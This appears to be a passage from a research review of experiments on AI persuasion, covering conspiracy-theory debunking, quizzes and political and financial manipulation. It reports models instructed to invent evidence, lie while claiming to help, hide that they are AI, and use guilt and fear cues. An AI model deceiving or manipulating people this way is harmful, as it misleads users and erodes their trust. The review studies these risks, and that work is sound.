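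The correction more than reversed the average rise in belief, but people who had heard only the case against their theory still ended with lower belief. In the experiment without safeguards, belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level after debunking alone, and 5.8 points below after the case for the theory followed by the correction. With the standard model, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2 points. The original arguments may have kept some influence. The model that gave the correction was also told to rebut particular false claims rather than the theory as a whole.

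The conditions were favourable for a correction because it came within minutes, the researchers themselves told people that the AI might have misled them, and the second model had access to what the first had said. Someone who has a similar conversation at home would have to suspect a problem before seeking a correction. A correction aimed at false claims would also have fewer of them to address if the conversation had misled by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

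### Four newer models

The fourth experiment randomly assigned 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2. The models had their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

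GPT-5.2 behaved differently, arguing for a theory in only 21.4% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined the task in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average in the group that was supposed to hear the case for the theory. The effect of telling a model to promote false beliefs therefore depends heavily on whether it complies, and the developers of these four models had evidently produced very different behaviour.

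Of the three models in the table, Claude made the fewest false claims, and belief rose most when Claude argued for the theory. A comparison of three models is only suggestive, but this one fits the finding that a persuader can promote a false theory with mostly true statements.

The rises are larger than the 11.9 points for standard GPT-4o, but this is poor evidence of a trend because the newer models wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as standard GPT-4o, and the participants were on average more than ten years younger. The researchers did not include GPT-4o in the fourth experiment for comparison.

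### Whether the two directions are equally strong

Costello and colleagues conclude that when the model could invent evidence, arguments for a conspiracy theory were not consistently less persuasive than arguments against one. In the experiment without safeguards, belief rose 1.5 points more when the model argued for a theory than it fell when the model argued against one (interval −1.0 to 4.0). With the standard model, the difference was −1.0 point (−3.6 to 1.7). A large difference between the average rise and the average fall is therefore unlikely.

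Because none of the experiments had a neutral group, this conclusion depends on how far belief would have drifted without the model's arguments. In the experiment without safeguards, the separate effects are:

effect of arguing for = 13.6 − drift
effect of arguing against = 12.1 + drift

Drift cancels out when the two effects are added, so the gap of 25.7 points between the two groups is a sound randomised result. The difference between the effects is 1.5 points minus twice the drift, so an upward drift of more than 0.75 points would mean that the arguments against the theory had the larger effect.

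The researchers left out a neutral group because control participants in earlier experiments had hardly changed their beliefs. The evidence for that is fairly good. Belief in the 2024 control groups fell by only 1% and 3%, and in the experiment by Ballot and colleagues it rose by 0.8 points. But those participants all believed their theories, and people who have just described themselves as unsure may give less stable ratings. It is more certain that, under the accuracy instruction, arguing for a theory had a weaker effect than arguing against it. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 6.4 points more than arguing for it raised belief, so the two effects would be equal only if belief would have drifted down by 3.2 points without any persuasion.

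The average changes were equal, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the experiment without safeguards, belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of these people, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But the scale could explain part of the difference. The average participant started at 55 out of 100, so their belief could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40.

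The narrow range of starting ratings also inflates the standardised effects. The rise of 13.6 points corresponds to g = 1.19 in the revised version, while the larger change of 16.8 points in the first 2024 experiment corresponds to d = 1.15. In the experiment after the attempt on Trump's life, debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points both on the participant's own theory and on a general question about a cover-up. The standardised effect was smaller on the general question (0.27, compared with 0.38) because answers to it varied more.

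The symmetry also applies only to people who were unsure. The experiments did not test firm sceptics, who might know enough to reject the model's claims, or firm believers, who might need much less persuading to become certain.

The effects on what participants were willing to say in public were far less symmetrical. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After hearing the case for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. People may worry about their reputation if they spread a claim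 that turns out to be false, even when they privately find it more plausible than before. However, participants did not have to publish their posts.

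## Experiments in which the model could deceive

GPT-4o was less than half as successful at promoting conspiracy theories when it was told to use only accurate arguments. This suggests that lying makes a model more persuasive, but other experiments suggest that it helps little, at least on political issues.

The researchers gave their models different instructions about the truth. Some permitted deception, letting the model lie if that would help, and some ordered it. Researchers can also assign a false conclusion without specifying how the model should argue for it, and the model may then have no honest way to do so. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) combined all three approaches in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They told a model to argue for wrong answers in a quiz, permitted it to lie about the questions and ordered it to lie about its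 own role.

| Experiment | Position the model argued for | Instruction about the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's deceptive prompt | A debatable policy claim | May invent facts and sources |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o | A mostly false theory | May invent evidence, or must be accurate |
| Quiz | The right or the wrong answer | May lie, and must claim to be helping |
| British political issues, one condition | A debatable policy | Must use fabricated information |
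| Google DeepMind, explicit prompt | A policy, fund or supplement | Must use manipulative cues |
| Google DeepMind, milder prompt | A policy, fund or supplement | Must not invent misinformation or deceive |

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and assigned 354 of them to be persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they were arguing for.

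For each question, a computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so each quiz taker received both honest and dishonest advice from the same partner. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web.

The questions came from three sets. Trivia questions asked whether a statement was true, for example that Marlboro was the first cigarette brand with a flip-top box. "Illusion" questions paired a real answer with an invented or absurd one. For the first person to land on the moon, the choices were Neil Armstrong and Lassie Armstrong. Forecasting questions asked about future events, such as a rise in Tesla's share price, so nobody yet knew the answer. For these, Claude had to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct.

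The researchers described the task in the prompt as a game with a consenting partner in which lying was fine. If the partner asked, Claude always had to claim that it was guiding them to the correct answer. It also had to write casually and make occasional typos, which would have made it harder to recognise as a machine.

The compliance rate is the share of answers that match the direction in which the persuader was pushing.

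| Persuader | Direction | Compliance | Accuracy | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% | – |
| Claude | Right answer | 88.61% | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| Human | Right answer | 85.13% | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude | Wrong answer | 45.67% | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| Human | Wrong answer | 35.36% | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Claude had a higher compliance rate than the human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers (95% interval 0.8 to 6.1) and by 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones (5.9 to 14.8).

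### Why compliance is not an effect

Claude's 45.67% compliance rate when it argued for wrong answers overstates how often it deceived people. People who worked alone gave the wrong answer 29.8% of the time, and each of those answers would have counted as compliance if a persuader had been arguing for it. The human persuaders' rate of 35.36% is only about 6 points above that baseline. Similarly, most of the people who complied with honest advice would have answered correctly without it.

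Across all questions, someone who ignored the persuader would comply about half the time, however much they knew, because the computer chose each direction of persuasion with equal probability. Overall compliance was 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, which is 17.5 and 9.9 points above this 50% baseline. By this measure, Claude had nearly 1.8 times as much influence as the human persuaders, although its raw compliance rate was only about 1.13 times theirs.

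The compliance rates also make honest persuasion look almost twice as effective as deception, while Claude changed accuracy by more when it was deceiving. Neither comparison is quite fair, because honest advice could correct at most the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong, whereas deception could spoil the 70.2% that would have been right. As a share of the answers they could change:

- Claude's honest advice corrected 12.2 / 29.8 = 41%, and its deception spoiled 15.1 / 70.2 = 22%.
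- The human persuaders' honest advice corrected 7.8 / 29.8 = 26%, and their deception spoiled 7.8 / 70.2 = 11%.

This may reflect how firmly people held their answers rather than an advantage for the truth. Many of the right answers came from people who already knew the fact, such as that Neil Armstrong landed on the moon, and hardly any argument would have changed their minds. Many of the wrong answers were probably guesses, which are easy to change in either direction.

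Quiz takers also followed Claude's honest advice more often than they answered correctly. This is probably because of the forecasting questions, on which an honest persuader's best guess could turn out to be wrong.

### A second model

Liu and colleagues then ran the quiz with DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Some of the conspiracies were real, such as the CIA's secret tests of LSD on members of the public. This follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the trivia and illusion questions.

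On those questions, participants complied with pushes towards wrong answers 34.7% of the time when the persuader was DeepSeek and 28.2% when it was a human, a significant difference. For right answers, the rates were 91.9% and 89.8%, which did not differ significantly. The participants came from separate experiments, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with Claude.

The follow-up did have its own group of people who worked alone, and they answered 75.3% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 83.6% with honest advice from DeepSeek and fell to 57.8% with dishonest advice. This 17.5-point fall is larger than the one Claude caused, probably because of the new questions. When DeepSeek pushed wrong answers, people gave them 34.7% of the time on the trivia and illusion questions and 42.2% of the time across the whole quiz, so they must have given them more often on the finance and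 conspiracy questions. Either they knew less about these subjects or they were easier to mislead about them.

### Falling compliance over ten questions

On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with the human persuaders. Compliance with Claude then fell by about 1 point per question while compliance with the humans stayed level, so Claude's lead was about 4 points by the tenth question. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so it had no lead by the end.

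Nearly all of the decline in compliance came from deception. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. DeepSeek's results had the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues think that quiz takers learned to discount a partner they had caught arguing for something false. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while the persuader argued for the wrong one. People who know more are more likely to have this experience and are also harder to persuade, which could also explain the drop. But then compliance with human persuaders should have fallen too, and it hardly changed (60.0% and 59.1%).

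Why people forgave the human persuaders is less clear. Perhaps they took a short message with a wrong answer for an honest mistake, but not a fluent and detailed case for Lassie Armstrong. The models may also have become predictable, and people who recognise a persuasive tactic may resist it. When the researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated rhetorical features in the conversations, it found an average of 5.3 for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders.

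The quiz made this learning unusually easy because the persuader pushed the wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where the partner knew better. A model that gave good advice for weeks and lied once would give its user far fewer chances to learn, so the result doesn't show that a deceptive model's influence fades in ordinary use.

### Expressed conviction

Liu and colleagues attribute the models' greater persuasiveness partly to the conviction with which they wrote. Claude used fewer hedges such as "maybe" than people did, and more maximizers such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". People tend to assume that confident speakers are knowledgeable.

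The researchers tested this with a mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into parts associated with measured features and a remainder. Claude led by 7.9 points in this analysis, and 1.4 of those points were associated with maximizers (95% interval 0.7 to 2.7). Another 4.8 points were associated with the amount of text, which was about 70 words per question for Claude and 14 for the human persuaders. That estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.9.

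Conviction is therefore the best-supported of the explanations tested, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the lead. The evidence is also only correlational, because the experiment didn't randomly assign some conversations to sound more certain. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so other features of the text must matter. A later comparison of models with human persuaders tested the conviction explanation again.

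The model's confident tone could also have contributed to the decline. In earlier research on advice, confident advisers gained credibility at first but could lose it once their claims proved false.

### The accuracy of political claims

Unlike quiz answers, most political arguments can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers have to check individual claims. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. On a subset of the claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

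Accuracy was lower in several of the most persuasive conditions. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the shares were 56% and 70% in the second experiment, and 72% and 82% in the third. Nobody had told these models to deceive. Accuracy may have been lower because a model that has to supply 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of well-established ones and adds doubtful ones.

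In the 500 conversations that the researchers had selected as likely to be the most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in a typical condition. Because those conversations also contained four times as many claims, the difference in numbers is larger still:

| | Claims | Inaccurate | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical conversation | 5.6 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 22.5 | 6.8 | 15.8 |

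The most persuasive conversations contained about seven times as many inaccurate claims and more than three times as many accurate ones. Either kind of claim could have persuaded participants, and the inaccurate ones could be a by-product of packing in more information.

Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. Larger commercial models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate. That was about the same share as for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and about 13 percentage points higher than for GPT-3.5.

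### An order to fabricate

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods themselves persuade by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information and comparing the results with those from the ordinary information prompt. The table shows this comparison alongside other changes that affected accuracy.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
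|---|---|---|
| Order to fabricate, Llama | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
| Reward model, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations, Llama | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The researchers see the fabrication result as some evidence that inaccurate claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause. The evidence is weak because the instruction to fabricate barely changed what the model did. At ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.51 percentage points would add about one false claim every four conversations.

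The experiment can't rule out that falsehoods are useless for persuasion, or that they are much more persuasive than ordinary claims. The reported p-value of 0.157 implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points for the change in persuasion. At the upper end, a quarter of a false claim per conversation adds 0.3 points, so a whole one would add more than 1 point, over three times the 0.30 points associated with each additional claim of any kind.

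It is unclear why the order had so little effect. Llama may not have followed it in many conversations, or may have invented details so plausible that the automated checker accepted them. The ordinary information prompt may also have already produced so many inaccurate claims that the order could add few more.

The result for imitation training is more informative in one respect, because the training raised the accuracy of claims by almost twice as much as the order to fabricate lowered it, without making the model less persuasive. But the training may also have changed the conversations in other ways that made up for a loss of persuasiveness. Across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. This agrees with the by-product explanation, but total and inaccurate claims tended to rise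 together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

### Manipulation in three domains

A persuader can also manipulate people without saying anything false, for instance by making them feel guilty. Google DeepMind, which had tested persuasion and deception on human participants in 2024, examined such methods in a study by Akbulut and colleagues. The study included 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and used Gemini 3 Pro as the persuader. The researchers compared the explicit and milder prompts with the one-sided cards that the control group read.

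The researchers repeated the experiment in three domains:

- **Policy:** participants considered a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition or donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group.
- **Finance:** they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask for professional advice or stake an additional $1 bonus on their choice.
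- **Health:** they chose between two supplements for a problem such as poor sleep. They could then ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The funds, supplements and campaign groups were invented, but participants learned this only in the debrief, so their decisions about the bonus seemed real to them.

Participants who started on the model's side, or at the midpoint, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the paper.

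| Outcome | Cards | Milder prompt | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for advice | 17% | 19% | 20% |
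| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for advice | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy and finance experiments, both prompts changed beliefs significantly more than the cards did. They also led more people to sign the petition and stake their bonus, but the differences in donations and requests for financial advice were not significant. In the health experiments, neither prompt detectably changed what people did, and the milder one strengthened preferences less than the cards did.

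Akbulut and colleagues say the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That ranking depends heavily on the cards. In each domain, between 49% and 59% of people strengthened their view after a conversation under the explicit prompt, with the highest share in health. The cards strengthened preferences for only 17% of people in finance, compared with 58% in health, where the cards showed reviews from people who had tried the supplement. The researchers acknowledge that these reviews may have appealed to participants more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

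They also found large differences between India and the other two countries. These comparisons pool participants who read cards with those who chatted, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the tasks as a whole, but not that the model affected them differently.

### Why more cues did not bring more success

Another model checked the policy conversations for manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies under the explicit prompt, which told the persuading model to manipulate, and in 8.8% under the milder prompt, which only gave it a goal. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two prompts.

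The effects of the cues may have partly cancelled out. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The total number of cues could therefore rise without any change in persuasion.

These correlations do not show what effect each cue had, because Akbulut and colleagues did not assign individual cues at random. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make these appeals look counterproductive even if they helped a little. The researchers also tested many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

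Errors in detecting cues would also hide a relationship. The judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline cases. Under both prompts, the persuading model also argued for its side for at least five turns. If ordinary arguments had already persuaded most of the people who could be persuaded, appeals to guilt and fear would have had little further effect.

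The explicit prompt made a significant difference to three of the eight outcomes in finance and health, all of them beliefs. The largest difference was in health, where 55% of people flipped their preference under the explicit prompt and 41% under the milder one. This may be because the supplements were invented. Akbulut and colleagues mention the ban on misinformation only for the milder prompt, and a model that must not make anything up has almost nothing to say about an invented pill beyond the description it was given. Participants also found the health model more repetitive and less knowledgeable under the milder prompt. The freedom to embellish may therefore have mattered more than the cues, but this is untested because the researchers did not count cues or check claims in the health conversations.

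### When lying adds persuasive power

The results on fabrication and on conspiracy theories are easier to reconcile if lying helps mainly when true arguments are scarce. Suppose a conversation has room for ten claims and the persuader uses the strongest ones available. There may be thirty good true claims for a congestion charge and as many against it, so being allowed to invent more helps little on either side. Someone who argues that NASA faked the moon landings may have only three true facts that sound suspicious, and there are none for Lassie Armstrong, so the persuader has to fill the remaining places with weak or invented claims.

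This explanation fits the conspiracy experiments well. A rule against lying should weaken persuasion most on the side with fewer true arguments. The accuracy instruction reduced GPT-4o's effect far more when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one, though partly because the model sometimes changed sides. In the quiz, Claude lowered participants' accuracy by 15.1 points. There are hardly any true arguments for wrong answers, so at least some deception must have worked.

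The instructions also differed in how much they changed the models' behaviour, which could explain the results equally well. The accuracy instruction lowered the share of false claims in favour of conspiracy theories by about 17 percentage points, while the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate political claims by only 2.5 points. The British information prompt also did not restrict models to accurate claims, and they already got many facts wrong before being ordered to fabricate. The comparison is therefore a poor test of how much lying would increase an honest model's persuasiveness.

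Other evidence on political questions is mixed. The models in the election experiments had instructions to stay truthful and still changed people's preferences, so falsehoods are not necessary for political persuasion. But the deceptive prompt was the most persuasive of the four that Anthropic tested on policy claims. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test the same model with an accuracy rule, with no rule and with an order to fabricate, and have it argue about both policies and disputed facts each time. They would also need to check that the share of false claims differed between the groups.

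Whether both sides have true arguments depends more on the specific question than on whether it is political. Most of the British issues concerned what a government should do, and each side of such an issue can usually cite real benefits or harms. A campaign that wants voters to believe an election was stolen has few true arguments to use, much like someone promoting a conspiracy theory. Even then, it may have more than it seems, because a persuader can also mislead people with true statements, as GPT-4o appears to have done in the conspiracy experiments.

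Most of these experiments also favor a model that lies, because participants talk to it once, cannot or do not check what it says, and never deal with it again. In the quiz, however, they met the same partner ten times, often knew the answer themselves, and became less willing to follow the model when it was wrong. Experiments with a single conversation measure what a model gains from undetected lies, but not how much trust it loses when people catch it lying.

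## Experiments that set models against human persuaders

Whether models persuade better than humans depends on which humans take part and what the experiment allows each side to do. The people who lost to Claude in the quiz had signed up through a survey website and were not chosen for their skill at persuasion. Researchers have compared models with other survey participants, campaign videos and, most recently, champion debaters and professional canvassers.

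### GPT-4 in a timed debate

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran 600 online debates with 900 Americans, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Each participant answered questions about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political party. A computer then assigned them a side to defend on one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) identifies as gpt-4-0613. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's answers.

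The two sides had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side they would defend, and again after the debate. The study measured how far they moved towards their opponent's side.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
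| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | 26.0% to 160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to 77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to 23.0% |

The table compares each opponent with a human who had no personal data. Only GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 steps on the five-step scale, equivalent to 9 points out of 100.

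Salvi and colleagues also say that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. This is the same odds ratio expressed as a probability, since 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It leaves out cases in which the two kinds of opponent were equally persuasive, so it does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

Because of a calculation error, the original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference in odds as 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people without it, but not that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The corrected result fits better with the British political experiments,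 in which personal information added less than half a point.

Participants in this experiment had to defend a position as well as listen to an opponent, and people sometimes persuade themselves by arguing. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants on average ended up closer to the side they had defended. Because every group debated, the results show which opponents were more persuasive, but not how far each one moved people compared with no debate.

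The human opponents were not especially strong. They were paid about $3 to take part, with no reported bonus for changing anyone's mind, and many had to defend a position they did not hold. In the debates where the human opponents agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal data still had an advantage, but the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3%. People who could see their opponent's personal data had no extra time to think about how to use it.

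GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than the human opponents did. About three quarters of the participants who debated it recognised it as an AI.

### Chatbots and campaign videos

Political campaigns can rarely debate a voter for ten minutes, so a video is a more realistic comparison for a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the two on the question of lower, in-state college fees for immigrants who are in the United States illegally. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 5,198 people to a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a three-minute persuasive video or an unrelated video. In the persuasive video, a teacher described students with excellent grades who could not afford college because of their immigration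 status. They chose this video because it had worked very well in an earlier experiment.

The chatbot, Claude, raised average support for immigrants by 0.363 steps on a five-step scale, and the teacher raised it by 0.349. Each gain is equivalent to about 9 points on a 100-point scale. The two were still about equal after five weeks. It made no difference whether Claude introduced itself as a human or an AI.

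In a second experiment with 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues compared the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The topics were college fees again, restroom access for transgender people, and a higher federal minimum wage, which the persuaders opposed. Across the three topics, almost the same share of people took the persuader's side after the chatbot as after the advertisement. On the five-step scale, the advertisements had a small but significant advantage of 0.059 steps, or about 1.5 points out of 100.

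The researchers based the chatbots' prompts on training materials for door-to-door canvassers, and told the model to listen actively, show vulnerability, acknowledge emotions and use language suitable for a 13-year-old. In the British experiments, a prompt based on deep canvassing was less persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, so these chatbots may have performed below their potential. The chatbots also wrote only 258 words in a typical conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second. In August 2025, chatbots with different prompts and newer models were clearly more persuasive than a campaign video on the college fees.

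### The meta-analysis of early comparisons

Hölbling and colleagues combined the debate experiment, the 2025 video experiments, the quiz and four studies of written messages. These seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons between models and humans. The average difference was g = 0.02 in favour of the models (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). If ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would run from about 1.4 points in favour of humans to 2.8 points in favour of the models.

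The difference in persuasiveness between models and humans varied across the experiments behind that average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. They tested whether it could be explained by the model, the subject area, or whether the persuader held a conversation or wrote a single message. None of these made a significant difference when tested separately.

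When Hölbling and colleagues put all three moderators into one analysis, these accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Relative to humans, models did 0.49 standard deviations better in conversation than in single messages. But the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive relative to humans than GPT-4 was, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results, so it can fit accidental patterns very closely, as Hölbling and colleagues warn. Their finding on conversation is plausible given other experiments, but this analysis adds little support for it.

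The pooled studies also used quite different designs and measures. The two video experiments supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants, so nearly half the participants came from experiments in which the human persuader was a recording. One study of vaccination messages asked readers how effective they found a message, which is a poor guide to whether it changes anyone's mind.

The models were already old when the analysis appeared. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies up to 22 May 2025 and included models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The average therefore describes the first few years of this research, mostly with short texts and non-expert human opponents.

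### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

From October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with much stronger human persuaders than those in earlier experiments. The 6,923 persuadees took part in 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments concerned attitudes to ten British policy proposals. In the fourth, a model competed against canvassers to raise donations for charity, and the model also won.

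The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders for the policy experiments. The table gives the model's lead over each group on the 0 to 100 scale, estimated from all three experiments together.

| Human group | Selection and preparation | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 members of the public, recruited through Prolific | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who got through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
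| Elite debaters | 56 debaters of world championship level, with time for research and about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 employees of a British firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them, who received the issues a week in advance | 5.9 |

The experts also had good reasons to try hard. The debaters could win bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same tiered prizes as the tournament winners. The tournament winners had practised during the contest, but the only feedback they received was whether they had reached the next round.

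The human canvassers shifted people's views by 6.9 points compared with the control group (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), a respectable effect for a conversation with a stranger about politics. The model's effect was 5.9 points larger (4.3 to 7.5), nearly twice that of the canvassers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report a lead of 6.0 points over the elite debaters, which differs from the 4.6 in the table because it counts only the models in the first experiment, the only one in which the debaters argued. The 4.6 is based on the average for models across all three policy experiments. The models in the first experiment were evidently more persuasive than that average, perhaps because the researchers did not use the same models each time, or by chance.

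The 6.0-point figure is the better comparison of the debaters with the model, because it comes from persuadees in the same pool who were randomly assigned to one or the other. The 4.6-point figure uses more data on the models but depends on the experiments being otherwise alike. The researchers found no meaningful differences between their experiments, so neither figure is wrong. However, the 4.6 and 5.9 figures don't show that debaters persuade better than canvassers, since the choice of analysis alone changes the debaters' figure by 1.4 points.

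A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders. The debaters had about 18 conversations each, too few to measure any one of them precisely, so the researchers estimated how much real skill varied within each group. Across the groups, the standard deviation was only about 0.7 points. A persuader two standard deviations above their group's average would therefore be only about 1.4 points more persuasive, far too little to match the model. The estimate for the debaters alone was zero, but they probably did differ in skill and the data could not detect it.

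### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

Until the second experiment, no human persuader had received feedback on how much they had changed anyone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the model that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the model would have written at key moments in their conversations.

The coached debaters still trailed the model by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching. The 1.9-point reduction does not reliably measure the benefit of coaching. Only 43 debaters took part after coaching, down from 56, and those who returned may have been keener or better. The second experiment also had no uncoached debaters, so a change in the models or the persuadees could account for some of the difference.

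In the same experiment, the researchers restricted some of the models to a human pace. An unrestricted model sent messages of 294 words on average, less than a second after the persuadee's reply. The uncoached debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. The researchers delayed the restricted model's replies and told it to keep its messages short, but it followed the length instruction only loosely. They therefore set a new target each day:

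target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, p is the share of conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If the intended average is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 after 40% of the conversations, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. The method matched the average length without making every message the same length.

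| Persuader | Words per message | Delay (seconds) | Points behind the unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted model | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted model | 294 | under 1 | – |

Restricting the model to a human pace made it 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it tied with the coached debaters. Each side of this comparison had over a thousand conversations, about as many as the canvassers had. Judging by the interval for the canvassers, the true difference could be about a point in either direction.

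The uncoached debaters were 6.0 points behind the model in their experiment, and the restricted model was 4.2 points behind in the next one. The restricted model may therefore have been slightly more persuasive than the uncoached debaters, but the two never competed in the same experiment.

### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the model persuades more because it can put more information into a conversation. The unrestricted model made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. If the number of claims explained the whole 4.2-point gap, and every doubling had the same effect, each doubling would add about 2.6 points.

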